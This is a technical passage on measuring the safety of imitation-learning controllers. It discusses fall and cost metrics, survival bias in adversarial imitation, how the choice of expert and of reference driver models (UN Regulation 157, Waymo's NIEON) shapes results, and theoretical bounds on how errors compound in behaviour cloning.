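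The hopper's episode ends when it leans more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), even if it might have recovered, so an early stop is not always a fall. The rule is also optional. The Farama Foundation explains that with terminate_when_unhealthy=False, the episode ends only at the time limit. A count of early stops would then be zero however often the hopper fell.

Gymnasium's HalfCheetah has no health rule, so its fall count is always zero. The reward doesn't reveal falls either, because a cheetah sliding on its back earns as much as one running upright at the same speed with the same torques. To count falls, an evaluator has to define a failure set. The observation includes the body's angle θ, which starts near zero, so l(x) = cos θ would work because it reaches zero when the body has tipped by 90 degrees. The evaluator would still have to decide whether a brief somersault counts as a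 fall.

### Accumulated constraint cost

Research on safe reinforcement learning usually keeps danger separate from reward. At each step the simulator charges a cost c, and the policy's expected total must stay below a limit b:

J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ b

The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later costs count for less. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a set of tasks built on this formula, most of them in MuJoCo. A robot incurs costs for entering a hazardous area, touching a pillar, knocking a fragile vase or going too fast. The paper reports the total cost per episode and sets the limit at 25.

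The speed tasks use the same bodies as the imitation studies. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page, the cost is 1 for every step above a threshold speed and 0 otherwise. The threshold is half the top speed that a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, reached after a million training steps. It therefore depends on how fast PPO moved the body rather than on the speed at which the body tends to fall. The hopper's threshold rose from 0.37 to 0.74 between versions, while the humanoid's dropped from 2.35 to 1.41.

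Ji and colleagues tested policies trained by reinforcement learning, but the same costs could apply to an imitation learner. Their cheetah trained with PPO scored a return of 7,014 and broke the speed limit in about 933 steps per episode. With PPO-Lag, which adds an adjustable penalty for cost to PPO, it scored 3,025 and never broke the limit.

An average cost within the limit can hide episodes that far exceed it. A hundred episodes meet a limit of 25 if each has a cost of 25, but also if 95 have a cost of zero and five have a cost of 500. Tail-risk measures, discussed later, address this problem. Averages over tasks have the same weakness. Ji and colleagues write that every constrained algorithm kept its average cost within the limit on the speed tasks. For one of them, TRPO-Lag, the average over the six bodies is 24.4, but its cost on the humanoid is 59.9, more than twice the limit.

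Totals also favour episodes that end early. If a fall ends the episode, a hopper that speeds for 20 steps and then falls has a cost of 20, which is within the limit, while one that speeds for all 1,000 steps without falling has a cost of 1,000. The speed cost is a reasonable measure of speeding, but falls need a separate count.

### Lost return

The last definition treats a policy as unsafe if its average return is too far below the expert's:

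J(expert) − J(learner) > ε

where J is the average return and ε is the largest acceptable loss. Menda and colleagues' "safety performance" is a measure of this kind.

A hopper that falls can earn the same total reward as one that stays upright. For each healthy step, a hopper earns 1 plus its forward speed, if we ignore the small deduction for torque. One that moves at 0.5 metres per second for the full 1,000 steps earns 1,000 × (1 + 0.5) = 1,500. One that moves at 2 metres per second for 500 steps and then falls earns 500 × (1 + 2) = 1,500.

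| Measure | Slow hopper | Fast hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Ended by a fall | No | Yes |
| Speed cost, current threshold (0.74) | 0 | 500 |
| Speed cost, earlier threshold (0.37) | 1,000 | 500 |
| Distance covered | 4 m | 8 m |

The two hoppers have equal returns, although the fast one always falls and the slow one never does. If the fast hopper lasted 600 steps instead of 500, its return would be 1,800, higher than the slow one's. With the earlier speed threshold, the slow hopper has twice the constraint cost of the fast one.

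Return can also drop when nothing dangerous has happened. PPO-Lag's cheetah earned 57% less than PPO's because it obeyed the speed limit. If PPO's cheetah were the expert, a test based on lost return would fail the policy that obeyed the limit. Return is still useful for measuring whether the learner performs the task, and a sudden drop is a good reason to watch the episodes.

### Rewards that favour staying alive

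Some imitation methods create a further problem, because the reward they train on can prevent falls without any help from the expert. In *adversarial imitation*, a second network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a given state and action came from the expert and not from the learner. The learner then trains by reinforcement learning on a reward computed from D. A common choice is

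r = −log(1 − D)

which can never be negative. Every extra step can therefore only add to the learner's total, while the end of the episode stops the payments. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that this amounts to a bonus for survival, whatever the expert did.

Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrated this *survival bias* by fixing D at 0.5 for every state and action. The reward was then a constant 0.69 per step and contained no information about the expert. The hopper still learned to earn a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and did better than behaviour cloning. Cloning was difficult in this test because they kept only every twentieth step of the demonstrations. A hopper that stood still for a full episode would also earn 1,000, from the health bonus alone.

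In a task that the expert finishes quickly, the same bias makes the learner dawdle. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Suppose the learner instead goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. A perfect discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 for the step to the goal, and D = 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. With natural logarithms, the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At a discount of 0.99 the totals are:

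- Expert's route: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78
- Route with a loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44

The learner gets more for going round in a circle than for copying the expert exactly.

The alternative r = log D is never positive and has the opposite effect. Each step lowers the total reward, so the learner may do best by ending the episode as soon as it can, and in Hopper the quickest way is to fall over. Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by also learning a reward for what follows the end of an episode, instead of assuming that reward is zero. The discriminator can then score how closely an ending matches the expert's behavior. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to reach a block quickly, the always-positive reward failed completely with 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected method learned quickly.

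A low fall rate in Hopper is weak evidence that an adversarially trained learner has picked up the expert's caution. A simple check is to train the same algorithm on a constant reward, as Kostrikov and colleagues did, and count how often the resulting policy falls. If it falls about as rarely as the learner, the demonstrations contributed little to safety.

### Per episode, per kilometre or per hour

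After choosing which failure to count, an evaluator still has to choose a unit for its frequency. Suppose three cars are each tested for 100 one-minute episodes, and the simulator puts a car back on the road after a crash so that every episode lasts the full minute. One car drives at 20 metres per second, another drives at 5, and the third stays parked. No episode has more than one crash.

| | Fast car | Slow car | Parked car |
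|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 120 km | 30 km | 0 km |
| Crashes | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Crashes per episode | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Crashes per hour | 7.2 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Crashes per kilometre | 0.10 | 0.20 | undefined |

If one car drives at a quarter of another's speed and crashes half as often per hour, it crashes twice as often per kilometre. When both cars have to make the same journeys, the rate per kilometre is the fairer comparison, because the slower car spends four times as long on the road. A rate per hour makes more sense for a machine that works a fixed shift, such as a patrol robot.

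Simulation studies most often report failure rates per episode, which depend on how long an episode lasts. Cao and Borrelli's episodes ran for up to 12 laps or 80 seconds. If the risk were the same on every lap, a violation rate of 15.3% over 12 laps would be about 1.4% per lap, and a rate of 1.0% would be about 0.08% per lap. But the risk may well be concentrated near the start, since some starting positions are probably harder than others.

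The same results give a rough estimate of driving time per violation. Twelve laps at 5.14 seconds take about 62 seconds, so plain imitation had one violation for every 7 minutes of driving and the alternating method had one for every 1.8 hours. Both figures slightly overstate the time between violations because they count every violating episode as a full 12 laps.

Distance is similarly easy to misread when a crash ends the run. Qiu and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated racing car, on a track that the learner had not seen. The car covered 68 metres on average before it either hit the edge or finished one lap, compared with 26 metres for behaviour cloning. If every run had ended in a collision, these averages would mean about 15 and 39 collisions per kilometre. Any completed laps would make the true rates lower, so a report should give the number of collisions alongside the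 average distance. It should calculate the rate as total collisions divided by total distance, because averaging the rates of individual runs would give far too much weight to a car that crashed after a few metres.

### Policies that stand still

The parked car in the table has a perfect record per episode and per hour. Trained policies can have a similar record. In the harder of Safety-Gymnasium's two goal-reaching tasks for the Doggo robot, Ji and colleagues' PPO policy had a return of 42.04 and a cost of 123.3. Seven of the eight constrained algorithms had a cost of zero, with returns between 0.02 and 0.09. The eighth had a cost of 3.3 and a return of 0.28. All eight were well within the cost limit but made almost no progress towards the goals.

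A robot that avoids collisions without reaching its goal may still move a lot. Qiu and colleagues compared their four-legged robot with one trained by GAIL, a form of adversarial imitation. With fewer than 60 demonstrations, the GAIL robot collided about as often as theirs but reached the goal much less often, because it circled the obstacles or walked past the goal. With more demonstrations, it took more direct routes and collided more. Qiu and colleagues attribute the circling to a reward that scores each state and action separately and gives little guidance over a long route. Survival bias could also cause it, and their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

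The usual safeguard is to count successes as well as failures, with success defined as reaching the goal without a failure event. Timeouts should have their own count. Suppose a cautious driving policy has 2 crashes, 58 timeouts and 40 arrivals in 100 episodes, while another policy has 5 crashes and 95 arrivals. The cautious policy crashes less than half as often per episode, but the crash rates per completed journey are almost the same, at 0.050 and 0.053, because the cautious policy times out in more than half of its episodes.

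## Choosing the expert that serves as the standard

A learner's excess failure probability depends on which expert the evaluator compares it with. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) report results on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. Their best learner, which drives from camera, lidar and radar data, completed 86.8% of the routes without an infraction. The rate was 92.3% for PDM-Lite, an existing rule-based expert, and 96.6% for LEAD, their own rule-based expert. If every other outcome counts as a failure, the learner's excess failure probability is 5.5 percentage points against PDM-Lite and 9.8 against LEAD.

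### Four kinds of expert

| Expert | Competent at | Can an evaluator query it in any state? | Evidence of its own safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | Earning reward in states like those it met in training | Yes, but the answer may be poor | Test episodes |
| Rule-based driver with privileged information | Situations its programmers anticipated | Yes, inside the simulator | Test episodes and inspection of the rules |
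| Model-predictive controller | Staying within stated limits, if its model of the system is accurate | Only where its optimisation problem has a solution | Proofs under stated assumptions, plus test episodes |
| Human | Ordinary driving and many unfamiliar situations | Slowly, and less reliably when someone else has control | Crash records or supervised tests |

The locomotion experiments described so far mostly used experts trained by reinforcement learning. Schoellig and colleagues list no intrinsic closed-loop guarantee for standard reinforcement learning methods, so an evaluator has to run the expert and count its failures. Model-predictive controllers can be guaranteed to respect their constraints, but that guarantee does not automatically extend to a network that imitates them. The network needs either an extra safety margin to cover its approximation error or a final step that moves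 each action back into the permitted range.

Rule-based drivers are common in CARLA. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) used one that knew the map and the exact position of every car and pedestrian. The expert drove at 35 kilometres per hour on straight roads and slowed down for turns. Unlike a human, such an expert can label millions of images without getting tired. Cai and colleagues point out that even watching a learner closely enough to intervene is a heavy burden for a person.

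The label can also come from an intermediate network trained to imitate the expert. In *Learning by Cheating* (2019), a first network with privileged information imitates the expert's recorded trajectories, and a second network that receives only camera images imitates the first. The first network can give an action for every command in any state, whereas a recording contains only the action for the command the driver was following, such as "turn left". However, the network's actions far from the recorded trajectories are extrapolations, so an evaluator should check them before using them as a standard.

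### Experts that fail

An evaluator should first measure the expert's failure probability, on the same routes and with the same failure event as the learner's. In Nguyen and colleagues' tables, the expert PDM-Lite has a CARLA driving score of 97 out of 100 on Bench2Drive's 150-metre routes, 73 on routes of about 2 kilometres and 36 on routes of about 12 kilometres. The score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. PDM-Lite completed the 2-kilometre routes in full, so it lost points there through infractions. Because the penalties multiply, the score would fall with distance even if the car drove equally well throughout. Even so, the 97 does not show that PDM-Lite can drive across a town without an infraction.

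If the expert is weak, an imitator can also match or beat it and still be unsafe. Cao and Borrelli's plain imitator had an excess failure probability of −10.5 points, meaning it failed less often than its racing expert, but it still failed in about one episode in seven. An evaluation can also limit the absolute failure probability, for example by requiring an excess of at most 1 point and a failure probability of at most 2%.

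Evaluators can also discard the expert's failed episodes before training, but those failures probably cluster in difficult conditions. If an expert crashes mostly in heavy rain, discarding its crashes leaves the learner with fewer examples of rain. The filtered recordings also can't be used to measure the expert's safety, since they leave out its failures.

Failures can be hard to find in recorded data. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, suspect that some human demonstrations of a hammering task were unsuccessful, because their returns are low. They could not easily replay the demonstrations to check, because the dataset contains the policy's observations but not the simulator's states.

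### States that only the learner reaches

An expert can perform very well from its own starting positions and still fail in the positions a learner reaches. A reinforcement-learning expert that runs a simulated cheetah well may hardly ever have encountered it on its back since early in training. If the learner flips the cheetah over, the expert will still output six torques, but they may be no better than the learner's. Even a sound expert has physical limits, like the pendulum motor that was too weak to recover the rod from some positions.

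An evaluator can test whether the expert is a suitable standard in the states the learner reaches by restarting the simulator from those states with the expert in control. Suppose the evaluator takes 200 states from two seconds before the learner's crashes, and the expert avoids a crash from 150 of them. The expert's behaviour is a reasonable standard in those 150 states. In the other 50, either the crash was already unavoidable or the expert failed to prevent an avoidable one. If a slower optimiser then avoids a crash from 20 of the 50, the expert failed in at least those 20. The remaining 30 are unresolved, because a still better controller might succeed.

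This test requires a simulator that can restore an exact state, and it adds at least one episode for every state tested. It is harder with a human expert, who would have to take over a car that is already skidding without knowing how it got there. Researchers can instead expose the expert to more states in advance. Codevilla and colleagues added noise to their expert's driving in 10% of the data so that the recordings included recoveries. This helps only with deviations of roughly the size they injected. An expert retrained on the learner's states may be more competent there, but it is a new policy, so researchers must measure its failure probability again.

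### What the expert sees and the learner doesn't

Suppose a van is parked beside the road in every episode, and in 10% of them a pedestrian is about to step out from behind it. The expert reads the pedestrian's position from the simulator and brakes fully (1) if someone is there and not at all (0) otherwise. The learner's camera shows the same van either way, so it has to brake by the same amount in both cases.

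The constant answer with the smallest mean squared discrepancy is the average of the expert's actions, 0.1. Its discrepancy is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, and no amount of training can reduce this. In general, the lowest mean squared discrepancy a deterministic learner can reach is

E[Var(expert's action | learner's observation)]

which is the variation in the expert's action that remains once the learner's observation is fixed, averaged over observations. It measures missing information and is the same for a well-trained learner as for a badly trained one.

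A careful driver who couldn't see behind the van would slow down every time. If the learner always brakes at 0.3, its mean squared discrepancy rises to 0.1 × 0.7² + 0.9 × 0.3² = 0.13. This learner is probably safer than the one that brakes at 0.1, but it scores worse on this measure.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of reducing the expert's advantage over the learner. They modified PDM-Lite to create the LEAD expert, which ignores pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights outside the learner's camera view. LEAD also drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, brakes near visible hazards without relying on their exact speeds, and leaves more room for oncoming traffic when turning across it. The researchers then trained the same learner on the same amount of data from each expert.

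| | 2-kilometre routes | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite's own driving score | 73 | 97.0 |
| LEAD's own driving score | 73 | 96.8 |
| Learner trained on PDM-Lite | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Learner trained on LEAD | 34.1 | 84.9 |

The learner's score on the longer routes rose by half, or 11.5 points, when LEAD replaced PDM-Lite as the expert, although LEAD itself scored no higher than PDM-Lite. Each learner score is an average over three training runs. The reported spread between runs on these routes was 4.4 points with PDM-Lite and 1.5 with LEAD, so the gain is fairly convincing. An evaluator who ranked the two experts by driving score would have had no reason to prefer either as a teacher.

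The other way to close the gap is to give the learner more information. The expert follows a detailed route, while the learner received only one target point on the road ahead. When that point lay in the next lane, the learner steered hard towards it and ignored the traffic. Nguyen and colleagues first changed how the network used the target point, then added the previous and next target points. These additions raised the Bench2Drive score from 87.3 to 89.3. On the longer routes, they raised the score by 1.4, which is within the spread between runs.

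Limiting the expert has drawbacks. Nguyen and colleagues tuned their limited expert by hand for CARLA and don't know whether the approach would carry over to learned or human experts. LEAD still uses the exact positions of the objects it is allowed to react to, so its record is an optimistic estimate of what is achievable with the learner's sensors.

A limited expert is still useful because it splits the excess failure probability into two parts. Suppose an expert with full information fails in 1% of episodes, a limited expert with only the learner's observations fails in 4%, and the learner fails in 6%. Of the learner's 5-point excess, about 3 points come from missing information and 2 from how it uses the information it has. More training might remove the 2 points, but only better sensors or a more cautious task design would remove much of the 3. If the limited expert uses its observations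 poorly, the split will overstate the harm from missing information.

### Several good actions

An expert approaching an obstacle in the middle of a wide road might steer −0.5 (left) or +0.5 (right) with equal probability, and both actions avoid the obstacle. A learner that steers 0 hits it, even though its action is 0.5 away from either of the expert's, while the expert's two actions are 1.0 away from each other.

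| Learner's steering | Mean squared discrepancy | Distance to nearest acceptable action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Crash |
| Always +0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | Gets past |
| Picks a side at random and keeps to it | 0.50 | 0 | Gets past |
| Switches side at every step | 0.50 | 0 | Crash |

The learner that drives straight ahead and crashes has the lowest squared discrepancy, so ordinary behaviour cloning would train a learner to do this. A rule that permits squared discrepancies up to 0.3 would let this learner drive every time, but would in half of all cases block a learner that always goes right.

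The usual repair is to measure the distance to the nearest acceptable action:

d(a, s) = min |a − a′| over all a′ in A(s)

where A(s) is the set of actions that count as acceptable in state s. This gives 0 for either side and 0.5 for driving straight ahead. The last row of the table shows a weakness. If the steps are short, a learner that keeps changing its mind has an acceptable action at every step and still drives into the obstacle. To catch this, the evaluator has to compare whole manoeuvres, such as the planned path over the next few seconds.

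The evaluator also has to construct the set A(s). One way is to sample a stochastic expert many times, which takes little computation but can miss rare good actions and will include rare bad ones. Another is to permit every action from which a safe continuation exists. Cao and Borrelli's safety filter makes this kind of check for one action at a time. If any steering between 0.4 and 0.8 clears the obstacle, a learner that steers 0.7 has a distance of 0 from A(s), even though the expert never steers 0.7. This method requires a reliable model of the car, and the set may include narrow escapes that no careful driver would choose.

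Human judgement can also define which paths are acceptable. Nguyen and colleagues used a Waymo benchmark based on human ratings of 5-second paths. It gives a planned path full credit inside predefined "trust regions" and exponentially less credit outside them. The human driver's own paths scored 8.10 and their best network scored 7.76, but a simple baseline based on the car's own motion scored 7.31. Because the baseline scored so close to the human driver, small differences in this score are hard to interpret.

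The evaluator can also use several experts and count an action as acceptable if it is close to any one expert's action. The evaluator must not average the experts' actions, because averaging a left turn and a right turn gives straight ahead. Each added expert needs its own safety check, since one reckless expert would make reckless actions acceptable.

### Human and synthetic demonstrations

Most of these problems are worse with human experts, so a method that works with a synthetic expert may not work with a human one. Orsini and colleagues tested this in a study of adversarial imitation, for which they trained more than 500,000 agents. For two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand, they used demonstrations from both people and a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

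The best settings depended on where the demonstrations came from. The best reward was log D − log(1 − D) with synthetic demonstrations and −log(1 − D) with human ones, where D is the discriminator's estimate. Giving the discriminator the expert's actions as well as the states helped in most tasks with synthetic data, but hurt performance with human data. Human demonstrations also worked better with smaller discriminators and more regularisation (techniques that limit overfitting), which suggests that the networks were fitting people's individual quirks.

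Orsini and colleagues offer several explanations. People pause to think, so in some states the most common human action is to do nothing. If a person waits for nine steps and pushes on the tenth, a learner that always copies the most common action will never push. The people also decided when they had finished, sometimes just before the door was fully open, whereas the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so the learner couldn't reproduce the human distribution of states exactly. Under an ideal discriminator, the reward that worked best with synthetic data infinitely penalizes visiting a state the expert never visits. The penalty under −log(1 − D) stays finite, which may be why that reward worked despite the mismatch.

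Two manipulation tasks are a weak basis for a general rule, as Orsini and colleagues acknowledge. They also measured return rather than accidents and didn't match the human and synthetic experts for skill, so "human" here partly means "less consistent". The later LEAD experiment is a useful check because it changed only how the expert drove, keeping the learner and the amount of data fixed. But it compared two synthetic experts, so it doesn't show how either would compare with a person. A study that uses only one expert should limit its claim to that expert.

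### Reference drivers in vehicle regulation

Road-vehicle testing has made its standard more explicit. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car within a lane. It entered into force on 22 January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). In an annex, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) classifies critical situations as preventable or unpreventable, depending on whether a simulated "competent and careful human driver" could avoid a collision. The automated system must avoid a collision in the preventable ones.

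The annex provides two driver models as guidance. When another car cuts in, the first model works as follows:

1. It detects the cut-in when the other car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds before it starts to slow down.
3. It brakes if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is below 2 seconds, and reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g after 0.6 seconds.

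Suppose the automated car is closing on the other car at 10 metres per second, and the other car is fully in its lane by the time they meet. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before braking starts, by 5.5 metres while the brakes build up and by 3.9 metres until the speeds match. The model therefore needs a gap of about 21 metres when it detects the cut-in to avoid a collision. A driver who starts braking half a second sooner needs only about 16. If the gap is 18 metres, the collision counts as unpreventable under the model, although the quicker driver would have avoided it.

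A difference of half a second is realistic. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) reconstructed 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in. They removed the human driver's braking and let each model drive instead. If the driver had not reacted at all, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

| | First model | Second model |
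|---|---|---|
| Typical braking compared with the human | 0.5 s later (median) | 0.7 s earlier (median) |
| Braked later than the human | 27 of 34 events | 10 of 38 events or fewer |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The first model didn't brake in four events, none of which led to a crash. The second model predicts the other car's path and brakes in proportion to the risk. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the human, once for a car two lanes away.

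The human drivers avoided every crash partly because of how the events were selected, since all 38 were near-crashes. Olleja and colleagues expect this to matter little, because only 3 of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes. They also doubt that these drivers, two-thirds of whom were under 35, were unusually careful. If they were not, a model of a careful driver should brake earlier than they did, but the first model does not. The second model may be too strict. It could avoid a crash by braking for a harmless wobble seconds before the real cut-in, and under the regulation the automated system would then be expected to avoid that crash too.

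Other driver models have done far worse. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) fitted a published model to 3,279 human lane changes and ran it in the same conditions. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases. The scenario also matters. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compared real traffic situations with simplified versions described by a few parameters, and found that the effect of simplifying them depended on the scenario type, the driver model and the pass criteria.

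Waymo uses a more demanding reference than the UN models. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of a sober driver who is always looking at the danger, with response times taken from human data. Both UN models can only brake, but NIEON tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and Waymo uses whichever has the best outcome. A real driver would have to choose without knowing the outcome. Because Waymo compares outcomes, the method also works when several actions are good, so the automated car can swerve left where NIEON swerves right.

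In reconstructions of real fatal collisions, the NIEON model prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk when it replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake. Waymo requires its system to do at least about as well as the model within each group of similar conflicts, because it considers beating the model in every variation impractical. The scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur, so the result does not estimate the overall crash rate. It also does not cover conflicts that the automated car starts.

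### Average, careful or ideal

Suppose a learner crashes in 30 of 1,000 simulated conflicts. Each row below compares it with a different standard, and all three comparisons are correct.

| Standard | Crashes per 1,000 | Learner's excess failure probability | Is the learner at least as safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 60 | −3 points | Yes |
| Careful driver | 20 | +1 point | No |
| Ideal driver with full information | 5 | +2.5 points | No |

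The average driver is the right comparison for estimating whether automated cars would reduce today's crashes. But that average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, so matching it is a poor defence for a crash that an attentive person would have avoided. The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) therefore rules out less skilled drivers as references. An ideal driver helps show how many crashes were avoidable, but no learner with ordinary sensors could be expected to match it.

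The best standard is usually a careful expert that receives the same observations as the learner. Its main drawback is that "careful" has to be defined with numbers, and changing one of them by half a second can decide whether a crash counts against the learner. Some driving benchmarks are more lenient and excuse a violation if the recorded human committed it too. Carefulness also includes behaviour outside emergencies, and Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, criticise scenario tests for concentrating on collision avoidance and neglecting the rest of a driver's behaviour.

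Simulated locomotion has no existing population of experts to average, and the expert is often whichever reinforcement-learning policy the researchers had available. They could train several policies, measure how often each one falls, and choose the standard before testing any learner. If they choose afterwards, their choice can determine whether the learner passes. A learner that falls in 3% of episodes can pass against an expert that falls in 4% and fail against one that falls in 1%, even if the two experts differ only in their random seed.

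## Why distance from the expert's action does not by itself measure danger

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second along a straight lane, and its policy chooses the car's direction at every step. The expert points it straight along the lane. A learner that always points it 0.02 radians (about one degree) too far left drifts sideways by 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 metres every second. The car leaves the lane after 2.5 seconds if it starts 1 metre from the left edge, but after only half a second if it starts 0.2 metres away.

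If the error instead switches between left and right every 0.1 seconds, the car repeatedly moves 4 centimetres to the left and then back again, and never leaves the lane.

| Learner's heading error | Room beside the car | Mean squared error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.02 rad left | 1 m | 0.0004 | Leaves the lane after 2.5 s |
| Always 0.02 rad left | 0.2 m | 0.0004 | Leaves the lane after 0.5 s |
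| 0.02 rad, switching side every 0.1 s | 0.2 m | 0.0004 | Never leaves the lane |
| None, except 0.63 rad for one step in 1,000 | 1 m | 0.0004 | Leaves the lane during that step |

The mean squared error is the same in every row because it does not account for how long the car errs in one direction or how much room the car has. A discrepancy rule, which compares each error with a fixed limit, could catch the single large error but could not distinguish the steady drift from the harmless wobble.

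### Bounds on how errors add up

Several theorems limit the damage that small errors can do. Ross and colleagues restate one that two of them had proved in an earlier paper on behaviour cloning. Let T be the number of steps in an episode, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If the learner's action differs from the expert's with probability ε, averaged over the states that the expert visits, then

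J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost. The square appears because the learner has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can raise the cost of every later step. The bound assumes nothing about how the system responds to mistakes, and in some tasks the cost really does grow this fast.

Their bound for DAgger adds a recoverability condition. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If the learner differs from the expert with probability ε in the states that the learner itself visits, then

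J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

This grows linearly with T as long as u does not grow with T, which requires an expert that can recover soon after a mistake. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T, and the growth is quadratic again. DAgger is meant to find a policy with a small ε on the states it visits, which is possible only if some policy of the chosen kind fits the expert well on all the data collected.

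Both bounds are easier to interpret when the cost is 1 at the first failure event and 0 at every other step, because J is then the failure probability. A mistake can add at most 1 to the total cost, so the bound for cloning shrinks to an excess failure probability of Tε. In the other bound, u becomes the largest increase in failure probability that one wrong action can cause. For example, a learner might disagree with the expert once in 1,000 of its own steps, over episodes of 1,000 steps. If u is 0.002, the excess failure probability is at most 0.2 percentage points. If u is 1, the bound is 100 percentage points and therefore useless, even though the learner disagrees with the expert just as often.

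Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found conditions under which cloning avoids the quadratic cost. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which makes the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. Instead of counting errors step by step, their proof uses the chance that the two policies disagree at any point in an episode. Until the first disagreement, both policies go through the same states. For a deterministic expert, this chance is therefore the same whichever policy is in control, so covariate shift adds nothing to the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

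shortfall in return ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the range of the total reward, n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The result depends on these assumptions:

- The expert is deterministic, and the learner can represent it exactly.
- The learner uses the same parameters at every time step. With separate parameters for each step, log|Π| grows with the episode and the quadratic cost can return.
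- The total reward stays within a fixed range. If the range grows with the length of the episode, so does the bound, but only linearly.

With a stochastic expert, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed then grows with the square of the episode length, even if the parameters are shared.

If only failure counts, R is 1 and the bound does not depend on the length of the episode. The bound is still too loose to certify a controller. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, it takes about 14,000 demonstrations to limit the excess failure probability to one percentage point, and a neural network can represent far more than a million policies.

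An experiment in Walker2D fits the theory. Foster and colleagues cloned a reinforcement-learning expert at several episode lengths and found that the shortfall in return, scaled for episode length, did not depend on the length. They did not count falls.

Their proof also shows that the share of episodes with any mismatch, unlike the distance between actions, does bound the danger. If the learner would have chosen exactly the expert's action at every step in 99% of the expert's episodes, its failure probability is at most 1 percentage point above the expert's. But a learner that outputs steering angles or torques almost never matches the expert exactly.

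### Continuous actions

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example of this problem. From n exact samples of a smooth function, a learner can predict the function to within about 1/n, but the chance that its prediction is exactly right at a new point can still be zero, however large n is. The ε in the earlier bounds is then 1, so they place no useful limit on the cost.

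Their main theorem shows that small errors can grow exponentially even in a well-behaved task. Its assumptions are:

- The system is stable. The effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is.
- The expert is deterministic, and its action changes smoothly with the state.
- The learner sees only the expert's recordings and does not know the system's dynamics.
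- The learner's policy is also smooth and depends only on the current state. It may add random noise, but the noise has to be the same in every state.

Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of such tasks. A learner can reach a small error ε on the expert's states in all of them, but in at least one, its closed-loop error after T steps is on the order of 1.05^T × ε, up to a ceiling. The multiplier is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

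To see how this can happen, imagine a car whose steering may have been wired backwards. The expert knows which way it is wired and never leaves the centreline, so the recordings don't show which way to turn the wheel to get back. A simplified version of their construction describes the car's offset x from the centreline as

x(next) = ±1.05 × x + action

where the learner doesn't know the sign. Near the centreline, any smooth policy responds roughly in proportion to the offset, with an action of k × x. Each step then multiplies the offset by either 1.05 + k or −1.05 + k, and no choice of k makes both smaller than 1.05 in size. Even with the best choice, k = 0, an offset of 1 millimetre grows to 1 metre in about 142 steps. This version leaves out the stability condition. In the full construction the system would settle down if the learner did nothing, but doing nothing would contradict the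 expert's actions in the recordings.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained controllers on a system built this way. In one run of ordinary cloning, the error on held-out expert data fell while the controller's closed-loop performance got worse. An evaluator who chose the checkpoint with the lowest held-out error would have passed over earlier ones that controlled the system better. Random commands did better than every learned policy, because the system was stable enough to damp their effects.

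The theorem has exceptions. Cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's recordings spread widely enough around its usual path, for example because someone added noise to its actions. Designers can also use policies outside the smooth, memoryless class that the theorem covers. A policy that commits to several actions at a time, called action chunking, showed no exponential growth in the experiment. If the system itself can be unstable, however, on some tasks no method that learns only from recordings avoids exponential growth.

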